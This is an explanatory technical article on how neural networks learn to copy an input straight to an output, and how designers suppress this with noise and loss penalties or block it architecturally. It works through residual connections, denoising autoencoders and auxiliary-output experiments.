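# Identity copying in neural networks: suppressing the shortcut with loss terms or blocking it in the architecture

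## What does it mean for a network to copy an input to an output?

Identity copying is when a neural network passes an input value straight through to an output, which can happen whenever the value it has to output is also among its inputs. The designer usually wants the network to work out that value from the other inputs, and so learn how the inputs relate. Copying earns a perfect training score without the network learning anything about that relation. Designers have two broad responses. Loss-based suppression adds noise or a penalty so that copying worsens the training score, but leaves copying possible. Architectural blocking builds the network so that an output cannot depend on the input it must predict.

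### Terms, and a measure of copying

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a list of inputs into one or more outputs through hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and usually applies a nonlinear function to it, commonly the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every training example comes with a target, the value an output should have, and the loss measures how far the output is from the target, often as the squared difference. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and training uses it to adjust the weights in many small steps to lower the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the outputs, so each output sends a training signal to every hidden unit that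 feeds it.

Suppose three thermometers hang in one room. A network receives their readings x₁, x₂ and x₃ and must output x₁. The intended task is to predict x₁ from the other two, so that a fault in the first thermometer shows up as a gap between reading and prediction. Consider outputs of the form

ŷ₁ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·(x₂ + x₃)/2.

With a = 0 the network does the intended task, and with a = 1 it copies. If each reading is the true temperature plus independent noise of variance σ², the average squared error is 1.5(1 − a)²σ², which falls to zero as a rises to 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards copying. A network that copies will never flag a fault, because its prediction matches the thermometer's reading even when the thermometer is broken.

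The number a is also the derivative of the output with respect to its own input, ∂ŷ₁/∂x₁: how far the output moves when x₁ alone moves. This derivative works as a measure of copying in any network. A value of 1, with zero for all the other inputs, means a pure copy. A value of 0 at every possible input means that the output does not depend on x₁ at all. (A value of 0 at a handful of test points shows much less.)

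The measure applies to the whole network, and the weights of single layers can be a poor guide to it. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest networks that can copy, two linear layers computing (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix. Setting both weight matrices to zero gives a perfect copy. So does any other pair of layers whose effects cancel, such as a first layer that doubles every value and a second that halves it. When Arditi and colleagues trained such networks to reproduce their inputs from noisy examples, the weights did not generally end at zero. The derivative of the whole network is the same in all these cases.

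The "I +" in that formula stands for a residual connection, which adds a layer's input unchanged to its output. In the notation of *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), the layer computes y = F(x, W) + x, where F is the part with weights W. Residual connections supply a ready-made direct path, which is any chain of connections through which an input can influence the output whose target is that same input. Papers on network design call the residual connection an "identity shortcut", but papers on anomaly detection, such as *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), use the same phrase for the failure in which a network ends up copying its input almost exactly.

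Designers also use masks and stop-gradients to try to control such paths. A mask is a fixed rule that sets chosen connections or inputs to zero. If masks cut every path from x₁ to ŷ₁, the derivative of ŷ₁ with respect to x₁ is zero regardless of training. A stop-gradient sends no training signal back, but it passes values forward unchanged, so it does not close a path.

### Three conditions

A network can copy an input to its output only if three conditions hold together. The network must be able to read the target off its input, and a direct path must carry the target to the output. The loss must also be as low for the copy as for the intended solution, or lower, as with the thermometers.

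A common method of anomaly detection trains a network to reconstruct normal examples, in the hope that it will reconstruct defective ones badly and so reveal them. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines this method when the network is a transformer, in which each block adds the outputs of two sub-layers to its input. If both sub-layers output zero, the block returns its input unchanged. Reconstruction is then perfect for defects as well as normal examples, so all three conditions hold. The paper proposes shuffling the input features and training the network to restore the original. If the sub-layers output zero now, the result is the shuffled features, which differ from the target, so the loss is large.

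Shuffling changes what the loss rewards but leaves the path from input to output intact. It makes copying harder, but the values are still in the input, so a network that can tell where each piece belongs could still copy the pieces instead of predicting them. Hiding part of the input and training the network to predict it goes further, because the hidden values are no longer there to copy. Predicting the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones also keeps the target out of the input. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* takes this approach.

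### Caruana and de Sa's extra outputs

The worry about copying is at least thirty years old. An early statement of it came from work on auxiliary outputs, which are extra predictions trained beside the main one and meant to improve what the network learns. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by risk at the time of admission. The database also held 35 laboratory results, but doctors usually obtain these only once a patient is in hospital, so Caruana used them as extra targets instead of inputs. The main and extra outputs shared one hidden layer, and training on the laboratory results shaped that layer in ways the risk prediction could use. The extra targets reduced errors by 5 to 10%, and the reduction was statistically significant at three of the five risk thresholds.

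To test whether the gain came from the content of the extra targets or just from having more outputs, Caruana shuffled the extra targets among the training cases on this problem and two others. Shuffling breaks the targets' relation to the inputs and changes nothing else. The benefit disappeared, so an auxiliary output helps because the network has to learn how its target depends on the inputs.

In the pneumonia case the designer had no choice about where to put the laboratory results. Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996), asked whether a feature that could serve as an input might sometimes do more good as an output. They built a small problem to find out. Two numbers A and B lie between −5 and 5, and the network must compute

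F1 = sigmoid(A + B).

It does not see A and B directly. It sees a 10-bit binary code for each, 20 inputs in all, and has to learn to decode them using 16 hidden units and only 50 training examples. A further feature is available:

F2 = sigmoid(A − B).

For random A and B, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so F2 alone is almost no help in predicting F1. In principle, F2 is still a useful input because A + B equals (A − B) + 2B, so a network that could undo the sigmoid in F2 would need to decode only B. Networks trained with backpropagation did not learn to do this. Over 50 trials, each with fresh data, the average root-mean-squared error on F1 for 1,000 test cases was 0.0648 without F2 and 0.0647 with F2 as a twenty-first input. With F2 as a second output, the error fell to 0.0631, a significant difference (p = 0.013). To predict F2, the hidden layer has to decode both A and B,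 which it also needs to do to predict F1.

The improvement is under 3%, on a problem that Caruana and de Sa designed to show it. They then tried features that correlate well with the main task, which were A and B themselves with noise added. These worked better as inputs when there was little noise, and better as outputs when there was more. With enough noise, using them as inputs made the network worse than having no extra feature, which never happened when they were outputs. A network that relies on a noisy input passes the noise on, while one that must predict the noisy value from clean inputs tends to smooth over the noise.

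A follow-up, Caruana and de Sa, in *Using Feature Selection to Find Inputs that Work Better as Extra Outputs*, moved to real data. The task was to decide whether the middle of a stretch of 60 DNA nucleotides marks a splice junction, a boundary between sequence that codes for protein and sequence that the cell discards. Each nucleotide takes three bits, which makes 180 possible inputs. A selection algorithm ranked them, and four networks used them in different ways:

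| Inputs | Extra outputs | Hidden units | Loss on test cases (cross-entropy) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 180 | none | 320 | 0.257 | 90.98% |
| best 30 | none | 320 | 0.180 | 94.16% |
| best 30 | next 30 | 800 | 0.167 | 94.32% |
| best 60 | none | 320 | 0.187 | 93.66% |

The same 30 second-rank features slightly hurt performance when used as inputs, but using them as outputs raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points over ignoring them. This gain is small, but Caruana and de Sa found it consistent enough across trials to be significant in a paired test. The network with extra outputs was also larger than the networks it was compared with. They had tuned the size of those networks but not of this one, which they expected to do even better with more units.

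### Why a feature on both sides invites a copy

In each of these experiments, a feature is either an input or an output. The two uses bring different benefits, and using a feature as both could combine them. Caruana and de Sa raised this possibility in the last sentence of the 1996 paper. They reported promising early results with techniques that let a feature serve as both while "preventing learning direct feed through identity mappings", but they gave no numbers and did not describe the techniques.

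It is easy to see what they had to prevent. Put F2 among the inputs of the first experiment and also among the targets. The total loss is (ŷ₁ − F1)² + (ŷ₂ − F2)², and its derivative with respect to any weight w in the shared layer is

2(ŷ₁ − F1)·∂ŷ₁/∂w + 2(ŷ₂ − F2)·∂ŷ₂/∂w.

The auxiliary output contributes to learning only through the second term. Once ŷ₂ copies F2, (ŷ₂ − F2) is zero on every example, so the term is zero for every weight and no longer pushes the hidden layer to decode A and B.

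The copy also needs only one hidden unit, because the sigmoid, though nonlinear, is almost linear near zero. If the unit receives only F2, with a small weight ε, its value is close to 1/2 + ε·F2/4, and a linear output unit can recover F2 by multiplying by 4/ε and subtracting 2/ε. The remaining error is about ε²·F2³/12, which for ε = 0.1 is less than 0.001. The other fifteen hidden units then serve only the main task. Such a network would probably perform on F1 like the one that had F2 only as an input, at about 0.0647, without the gain from the extra output. If the feature were noisy, the copy would reproduce the noise too, so the network would lose the smoothing as well as the decoding.

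Their later work took a different approach. The DNA study used each feature as either an input or an output, but not both. The abstract of Caruana and de Sa's *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable Selection Discards* (2003) describes the same division on three synthetic and two real problems, with selected variables as inputs and some of the discarded ones as extra outputs. According to *Multi-task learning* (2019), a listener's summary of a talk Caruana gave that year on practical tricks, he still recommended turning unavailable or discarded features into outputs. The summary's list doesn't include using a feature as both input and output. Using each feature in only one role avoids the direct copy, but the main task never gets both the feature's value and its training signal.

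### Shortcuts, memorisation and collapse

Copying resembles a better-known failure, shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes, so its accuracy falls to chance when the objects move.

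A copy is also an unintended solution, but it does not fail in this way. The rule "output what came in" is correct for any input, so testing on unfamiliar data with the same loss will not expose it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks (2025)* measures shortcut learning by how much a network's error on clean test data rises after training on skewed data. For a pure copier that rise is zero, since it makes no errors in either case. Detecting it requires changing the input and watching the output. If x₁ rises by ten degrees and the other thermometers stay the same, the copier's output also rises by ten, while the output of a network that does the intended task does not change. Without such a test, the damage from copying shows up only elsewhere, in a main task that gets no help or a defect that nobody notices.

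Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, with separate weights for every position in the picture. They say in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere, "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design", so the architecture would make an extra loss term unnecessary.

Copying also differs from memorisation. A network that has memorised its training examples gives the right answers for them but poor ones for new examples, while a copier stores nothing and copies new inputs perfectly. Collapse is closer to the opposite of copying. A collapsed network gives the same representation for every input, so its derivative with respect to the input is 0, whereas a copy's is 1. Collapse is a risk when a network produces its own targets, as it does when it predicts its own activations.

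### When designers want a copy

The ability to copy an input is sometimes useful. The machine-learning researcher John Langford's blog post *Idempotent-capable Predictors* gives two reasons to want learning methods that can easily return one of their inputs as the prediction. First, engineers who build large systems out of learned parts need outputs that can serve as inputs elsewhere. Second, if an older system already makes decent predictions, a new learner that takes those predictions as an input should do at least as well, so it must be able to pass them through unchanged. Linear regression can do this by putting a weight of 1 on that input and 0 on the rest. Logistic regression cannot, because it passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and regression trees need many splits to do it. Langford was unsure how much the property matters in practice.

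Residual connections rest on a similar idea. Kaiming He and colleagues, who proposed them in 2015, reasoned that if a layer works best by leaving its input unchanged, that should be easy to learn, and that pushing weights to zero is easier than fitting the identity with a stack of nonlinear layers. *Self Identity Mapping* (2025) goes further and explicitly rewards reproducing the input. It attaches a small decoder to each block and trains the two together so that the decoder can recover the block's input from its output, which keeps the block from discarding information.

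In Langford's case, the network does not have the target, but the older system's prediction is evidence about it, so copying that prediction is a sensible first guess. In *Self Identity Mapping*, the decoder receives only what the block outputs, so a good reconstruction is evidence that the information survived. With the thermometers, or with F2 on both sides, the network already has the target, so reproducing it does not provide any evidence.

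## Why does training find the copy so easily?

A copy can have the lowest possible loss, but training may still not reach it. Gradient descent takes small steps from a random start, so it can settle on another solution or progress very slowly. In a single linear layer, the gradient leads straight to the copy. A network with residual connections starts close to the copy, but plain deep networks, which lack these connections, often miss it.

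### One linear layer

A layer that computes Wx, where W is a square weight matrix, can be trained to reproduce x with the loss L = E‖Wx − x‖², where E is the average over the training examples. The layer copies its input when W = I.

Let D = W − I, so that the error on one example is the vector Dx. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input xⱼ and feeds output i, so raising it slightly changes the squared error at the rate 2(Dx)ᵢxⱼ. Averaging over examples and collecting all the weights into a matrix gives

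∂L/∂W = 2(W − I)Σ, where Σ = E[xxᵀ].

The matrix Σ holds the average product of every pair of inputs, which is their covariance if each input has mean zero. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2018) derives a gradient of this form for any linear target matrix, and the copy is the case where that matrix is I.

Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the gradient, so each step replaces D by D(I − 2ηΣ). The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions in which the inputs vary independently. Along a direction with variance λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηλ, so the error shrinks fastest where the inputs vary most.

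The three thermometers from the previous section show what this means in practice. Suppose the layer must reproduce all three readings, each expressed as a deviation from its long-run average. Let the true temperature have variance 0.3 and each thermometer add independent noise of variance 0.1. When all three readings rise and fall together, they move along a direction with variance 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. There are two independent ways for them to disagree, and each has variance 0.1. With η = 0.1, a step multiplies the error by 0.8 in the shared direction and by 0.98 in the other two. Starting from W = 0, training goes like this:

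| Steps | Error left, shared direction | Error left, disagreements | Weight from x₁ to ŷ₁ | Weight from each other reading to ŷ₁ | Gap if thermometer 1 drifts by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 7.1° |
| 20 | 1% | 67% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 4.5° |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 13% | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.9° |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1° |

After 20 steps the loss has fallen by 93%, but the layer still relies partly on the other two thermometers, so a drifting thermometer still produces a visible gap. The remaining 180 steps reduce the loss only a little but remove almost all of that gap. The layer therefore learns the relation between the readings first, because the shared direction has the most variance, and then unlearns it as the weights approach the copy. A larger step size speeds this up only to a point, because above η = 1 the error in the shared direction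 would grow at every step.

If the inputs never vary along some direction, λ is zero and each step multiplies the error by 1. The weights along that direction keep their random starting values however long training lasts, so a linear layer learns to copy only the kinds of variation in its training data.

### Why depth makes copying harder

With two layers, the gradient for each layer includes the weights of the other. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, solved this case exactly for linear networks. Along a direction with variance λ, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two layers and w = w₂w₁ their product, so w = 1 copies the input. If the two weights start equal and the inputs have no noise, w grows at a rate proportional to λw(1 − w). In a single layer, the rate is proportional to λ(1 − w).

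That factor slows the start of training when the weights are small. A single layer learns fastest at w = 0, while a two-layer network with small weights barely moves at first, then learns quickly and levels off near w = 1. This initial delay is ten times as long for a variance of 0.1 as for a variance of 1. If the weights start at exactly zero, the gradient is zero and learning never starts. Hardt and Ma point out that in any deeper linear network in standard form, the gradient is also zero when every weight matrix is zero, even though that is a bad solution.

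Real networks show a related difficulty. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) trained plain convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by using the same 18 layers and making the other 16 copy their input. Instead it had a higher error, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting was not the cause. The paper considers vanishing gradients an unlikely cause, since signals did not vanish in either the forward or backward direction, and suggests that the identity itself may have been hard to learn.

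### Residual connections start from the copy

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" introduced the residual connection, x + F(x), so a block whose weights are all zero returns its input instead of zero. With residual connections, the 34-layer network reached 25.03% error and the 18-layer network 27.88%, so the extra depth now helped.

Hardt and Ma proved that the bad starting point disappears in a linear network of this kind if each layer's weight matrix A shortens every nonzero vector it multiplies. I + A then can't cancel a signal completely, and the gradient vanishes only at the best solution. When the target is the input itself, training starts at that solution, A = 0. With one residual layer, W = I + A and the gradient is 2AΣ, so at A = 0 the loss and gradient are both zero and there is nothing left to learn.

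Stacking blocks does not dilute the copy. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, the expansion of a network of L residual blocks is

x_L = x₀ + F(x₀) + F(x₁) + … + F(x_{L−1}),

where x₀ is the input and each F has its own weights. The input arrives at every depth with a coefficient of exactly 1, as long as no other operation sits on the residual path. To output something other than a copy, the blocks have to produce the difference, and to suppress the input entirely they have to produce −x₀.

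Networks usually start from random weights rather than zero, so their initial output is not an exact copy of the input. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measures how close the output is to a copy in a 48-block network. A signal can pass through or bypass each block, and the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a sum over all such routes. At the start of training, the routes that bypass most of the blocks dominate this sum, more so when the initial weights are smaller.

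The input stays prominent after training too. He and colleagues found in 2015 that the learned F generally had small outputs. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares the two branches in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. Most of the information went through the residual connections, judging by the size of the signals. When models were trained without residual connections in one block, the layers before and after that block had very little in common.

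When the input contains the target, a residual network starts training close to the copying solution that its designer wants to avoid. This problem does not arise in image classification, where the target is a label that does not appear among the inputs.

### Plain networks that learn something else

Without residual connections, the outcome depends heavily on the type of network. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce their input, sometimes from only one image, a handwritten "7". Every network could represent the identity, and all of them learned to reproduce the training image. The researchers then fed in other digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns to see what rule each network had learned.

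| Network | Training data | Output for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 layer | one digit | mostly random noise |
| Fully connected, deep | one digit | the "7", whatever the input |
| Convolutional, up to about 5 layers | one digit | close to a copy |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | one digit | edges of the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | one digit | the "7", whatever the input |
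| Fully connected, 1 or 10 layers | 60,000 digits | good for digits, poor for other patterns |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | 60,000 digits | a reasonably good copy |

The single-layer result follows from the gradient derived above. With one training image, Σ has variance in only one direction, that of the image. Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained layer copies the part of a new input that lies along this direction and multiplies the rest by its random initial weights, which produces the noise. Even a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits has almost no variance in many directions. The corners of these images are blank, for example, so a fully connected layer learns almost nothing about copying patterns there.

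A convolutional layer avoids this because every patch of an image is a separate example for its shared filter. One 28 × 28 image contains 784 patches, and a 5 × 5 filter has only 25 weights. If the patches vary enough to span the space of 5 × 5 patches, a single-layer convolutional network is certain to learn the identity from one image. Bigger filters weaken this advantage. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the filters in a five-layer network from 5 × 5 towards 57 × 57, the outputs grew blurrier, and networks with the largest filters tended strongly to produce the training image whatever the input.

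The deep networks trained on a single image of a "7" memorised it and output it for every input. Gradients too weak to train the lower layers cannot fully explain this, since the same 20-layer design learned to copy when trained on 60,000 images. With a single image, a constant output and a copy both give a perfect training score, so the score cannot explain why some networks learn the constant and others learn to copy.

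These experiments show that training finds the copy easily only in some designs. It does so in linear layers along directions where the data vary, in shallow convolutional networks, and in networks whose residual connections supply the copy from the start. Many deep fully connected networks do not learn it easily, nor do deep convolutional networks trained on little data. Copying is easy in most designs in current use, because transformers have residual connections throughout.

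### Weakening the identity path

If residual connections hold a network near its input, reducing their weight should let the deeper layers develop more abstract features. In 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, tested this idea on two kinds of image model. They replaced x + F(x) in block l with αₗx + F(x), and let the factor αₗ fall steadily with depth:

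αₗ = 1 − (1 − α_min)·l/L.

The first blocks are then almost ordinary residual blocks, and the last block's residual path is scaled by α_min. The original input reaches the end multiplied by the product of all the factors. In a 12-block transformer with two residual connections per block and α_min = 0.6, this product is only a few thousandths.

One of the two models was a masked autoencoder, in which an encoder processes the visible patches of an image and a decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. Hiding the pixels already rules out copying them. Zhang and colleagues studied a subtler effect, in which fine detail from the input fills the deeper layers and leaves less room for features that describe objects. They measured the quality of the features by freezing the encoder after training and classifying ImageNet photographs from its output.

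| Test on ImageNet | Standard residual connections | α_min = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Majority class of the nearest images | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Retraining the whole network on labels | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The second test compares images directly by their features, and accuracy more than doubled. In the third, all the weights can change, and the standard network still did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues argue that this last test is a poor measure of the original features, because retraining can change them a lot. Even so, the change would not help someone who plans to retrain the network.

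The modified autoencoder also needed extra connections that carried early encoder features straight to the decoder. On a smaller set of 100 classes, the linear classifier reached 76.5% with standard residual connections and 83.6% with weakened ones plus the extra connections, but only 61.5% with weakened ones alone. Predicting pixels requires fine detail, which the last encoder layer has to hold unless there is another route to the decoder. The extra connections provide that route, so the input detail still reaches the output but bypasses the rest of the encoder.

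In further trials on the 100 classes, the gain seems to come from weakening the residual path. Multiplying only F by √0.5 gave 76.9% accuracy, hardly better than the standard network, while multiplying both F and the residual path by √0.5 gave 82.6%. When the factors were learned during training, accuracy was 79.5%, lower than with the fixed schedule. The highway network, an older design, also learned how much of its input to pass on, and Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that most of its gates settled near full copying. Nothing in training favors weakening the path if the benefit appears only in a later test.

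The other kind of model was a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. Here the input does contain part of the answer. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. In a large transformer after 400,000 training steps, adding long connections from early to late layers improved the FID from 17.2 to 16.5. Also weakening the residual path, with α_min = 0.8, improved it to 11.8, so most of the improvement came from the weaker path.

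Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the gains come from lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions the features use. It equals −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, scaled to add up to 1. Each pᵢ is the share of the variation in one direction, so the measure is zero if all the variation lies in one direction and highest if it is spread evenly. A copy preserves every direction of its input, so it tends to keep the rank high. The evidence for the conjecture is a correlation. Early in training, networks with smaller α_min had both lower rank and better accuracy, but the pattern became less regular later, perhaps because F grew to compensate for the weaker path.

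The method is also sensitive to how far the path is weakened. Training became unstable at α_min of about 0.4 or below, and at 0.7 or below the last layer of each F had to start at zero to stop the features from growing rapidly. Deeper networks needed a higher α_min, and results were best when the product of all the factors was between 0.001 and 0.01. The method does not carry over easily to contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell images apart and so raises the rank.

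This sensitivity may reconcile the gains with an earlier result that seems to contradict them. In 2016, He and colleagues halved the signal on all 54 residual connections of a 110-layer image classifier, and the network failed to train properly. When they halved F as well, it trained, but its error rate was 12.35% instead of 6.61%. Halving a signal 54 times leaves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it, compared with a few thousandths in the masked autoencoder. The training signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back along the residual path, so almost none of it could return that way in the classifier. The networks and tasks also differ, so the size of the reduction is probably not the whole explanation.

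### Removing the path altogether

*Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) went further and removed the residual connections from the encoder of a diffusion model. The FID improved from 8.98 to 7.68 in a model with 458 million weights and from 7.27 to 6.81 in one with 675 million. The features also became better at separating objects from their background. A method using them to find the main object in a photograph without labels succeeded on 58.4% of images in one collection, up from 42.5%.

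Two additions made this possible. The first was a special choice of initial weights, without which the smaller model's FID rose to 9.86 and most of the features collapsed. The second was to give the decoder the sum of all the encoder blocks' outputs and the unprocessed image patches, so input detail still reaches the decoder by another route, as in the masked autoencoder. When Ji and colleagues made both additions to the standard encoder, its FID worsened to 10.90, so the additions cannot account for the improvement. The team trained for only 80 passes through the data at one image size, and it is unknown whether the advantage would last through longer training.

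Networks without residual connections can be fragile. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found that a vision transformer's attention layers fail catastrophically without these connections, while its other parts still work reasonably well. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports that the rank of the features shrinks from layer to layer in transformers without these connections. In two of eight training runs with nine layers, the final features varied along about one direction, and accuracy was no better than guessing. Lower rank therefore helps only up to a point, and at the extreme it is the collapse described in the previous section.

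Choosing the initial weights carefully prevents much of this. *Cutting the Skip* derives initial weights that restore most of the stability that residual connections provide. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) adds a different optimiser and finds that the resulting networks are easier to compress but somewhat less accurate.

Removing residual connections does not prevent copying. The five-layer convolutional networks in *Identity Crisis* had none and learned to copy after training on a single image. A plain layer can represent the identity, and training may find it if the loss rewards copying. Keeping residual connections can undo other precautions, such as an attention mask, because they carry values past the mask.

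In language models, the loss works against the default copy, because the model must predict the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position, and repeating the current one is usually wrong. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, translated the state of each layer of the model Gemma-2-2B back into tokens, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The states resembled the current token until around layer 17 of 26 and the next token after that, so training had overcome the default, but only late in the network.

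Lys and colleagues then trained small language models that could learn where to weaken the residual path. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on all four text collections they tried. They did not remove the path completely, because doing so made training worse.

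## How far can noise and loss penalties suppress copying?

The designer can choose how strongly noise or a penalty discourages copying, but in their usual forms neither reduces it to zero. A network with two weights shows why.

### One weight for copying, one for the intended task

Suppose a network must output c, where c = z + e. Here z is what the other inputs reveal about c, and e is an independent remainder with mean zero and variance s². The network also receives c itself, with noise n of variance ν added, and it outputs

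ŷ = a·(c + n) + b·z.

As with the thermometers, the weight a measures copying, and the intended task corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1. Substituting z + e for c gives the error

c − ŷ = (1 − a − b)z + (1 − a)e − an.

The three terms are independent, so the average squared error is

(1 − a − b)²·var(z) + (1 − a)²s² + a²ν.

Choosing b = 1 − a removes the first term, whatever the value of a. The derivative of the rest with respect to a is −2(1 − a)s² + 2aν, which is zero when

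a = s²/(s² + ν).

For s² = 0.25, this gives the following results. The last column lists the gap between c and the prediction if c is a thermometer reading that drifts by 10° while z stays the same.

| Noise variance ν | Copying weight a | Weight b | Training loss | Gap after a 10° drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5° |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8° |
| 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 9° |
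| 24.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.2475 | 9.9° |
| connection removed | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 10° |

A little noise removes half of the copying, but removing the last part takes much more. Reducing *a* from 0.1 to 0.01 requires increasing the noise variance elevenfold.

A penalty on a can replace the noise. If the network receives c exactly and the designer adds νa² to the loss, the total loss is the same expression as before, so the best a and b are also the same.

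The penalty never pushes a all the way to zero. At a = 0, increasing a lowers the prediction error at a rate of 2s², which is 0.5 here, while the penalty rises at a rate of 2νa, which is zero. A small amount of copying therefore lowers the total loss, however large ν is. Training settles where the penalty rises as fast as the prediction error falls, 2νa = 2(1 − a)s². For ν = 1 this happens at a = 0.2, where both rates are 0.4.

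Some penalties can reduce a to exactly zero. The penalty λ|a| has slope λ even for the smallest positive a, so the best a is zero if λ is at least 2s² and 1 − λ/(2s²) otherwise. Penalising the squared weights of a two-layer copying path has a similar effect, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2|w₁w₂|. But whether a reaches zero depends on the data. With λ = 0.5, the best a is zero when s² = 0.25 but rises to 0.5 if s² doubles. Removing the connection instead makes a zero for any s².

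In all these formulas, copying increases with s², the part of the target that the other inputs cannot explain. A network therefore copies most where the intended task is hardest. It also copies more if it has not yet learned the intended task or is too small to learn it. For example, if var(z) = 1 and b stays at zero, the best a for ν = 1 is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56, instead of 0.2.

Whether the remaining copying matters depends on the purpose. If the input will be just as noisy in use, a = 0.2 is the best linear solution, with an error of 0.2 compared with 0.25 for a network without the connection. A fault detector may tolerate losing a fifth of its signal at that setting. If the result is valid only when a is zero, no finite ν is enough.

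### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that reconstructs its own input from a hidden layer. Designers used to prevent copying by making that layer narrower than the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed corrupting the input instead, which allows a hidden layer of any width. Each training step has four parts:

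1. Take a clean example x and make a corrupted version x̃, for instance by setting a randomly chosen fraction of its values to zero.
2. Compute the hidden layer h = sigmoid(Wx̃ + b).
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = sigmoid(W′h + b′).
4. Compare x̂ with the clean x and adjust the weights.

The corruption changes each time the same example comes up. Researchers had trained networks to remove noise in the 1980s, mainly to study how many patterns a network could memorise. Vincent and colleagues wanted useful features for a later classifier, and they wrote that an autoencoder trained this way "cannot learn the identity".

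When the input is corrupted, an exact copy no longer gives a perfect score, but partial copying can still lower the loss. With Gaussian noise, the formula above gives the amount of copying. Masking leaves most values intact, and the network can still reproduce those perfectly by copying them. If exact zeros are rare in the data, a nonlinear network could learn to recognise the masked positions, predict those values from the rest and copy everything else. Given a complete input after training, such a network would copy all of it.

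Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, introduced an adjustment that bears on this problem. They gave corrupted and intact values separate weights in the loss:

α·Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² over corrupted values + β·Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² over intact values.

When β, the loss weight on intact values, is above zero, the network spends some of its capacity on encoding and decoding those values. Setting β = 0 removes the reward for copying them, but the loss then no longer constrains the output at intact positions, so the network may still copy there.

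Gaussian noise has a different weakness when it is added to every input, as in a standard denoising autoencoder. In the two-weight example, only c was noisy. If z receives independent noise of the same variance, then with var(z) = 1, s² = 0.25 and ν = 1 the best weights are a = 0.43 and b = 0.29, so the network relies more on the noisy copy c than on z. More noise lowers both weights, but a/b = 1 + s²/ν + s²/var(z), so a stays larger than b at any noise level. Noise discourages copying most when it is added only to the value being predicted and the other inputs stay clean. If there are many other inputs, their combined weight can still exceed the copy's. For linear autoencoders, a matrix formula gives the exact balance.

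A network that must predict one input from all the others can still copy if another input is nearly identical. Vincent and colleagues argued in 2010 that masking a larger fraction of the inputs makes this copying unreliable, because the near-duplicate is often masked too. If half the inputs are masked, the near-duplicate of a masked input is also masked about half the time, and the network then has to use other relations between inputs. Cutting only the connection from an input to its own output would not have this effect.

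The same paper compared what networks learned with and without noise. On 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs, an autoencoder with 200 hidden units and no noise learned weight patterns that looked random. With weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, some units responded to small blobs, but none learned anything more structured at any of ten penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the units learned to detect edges at particular angles. On handwritten digits, networks that started from the same random weights learned larger features when trained with more noise, from small blobs to pen strokes and parts of digits.

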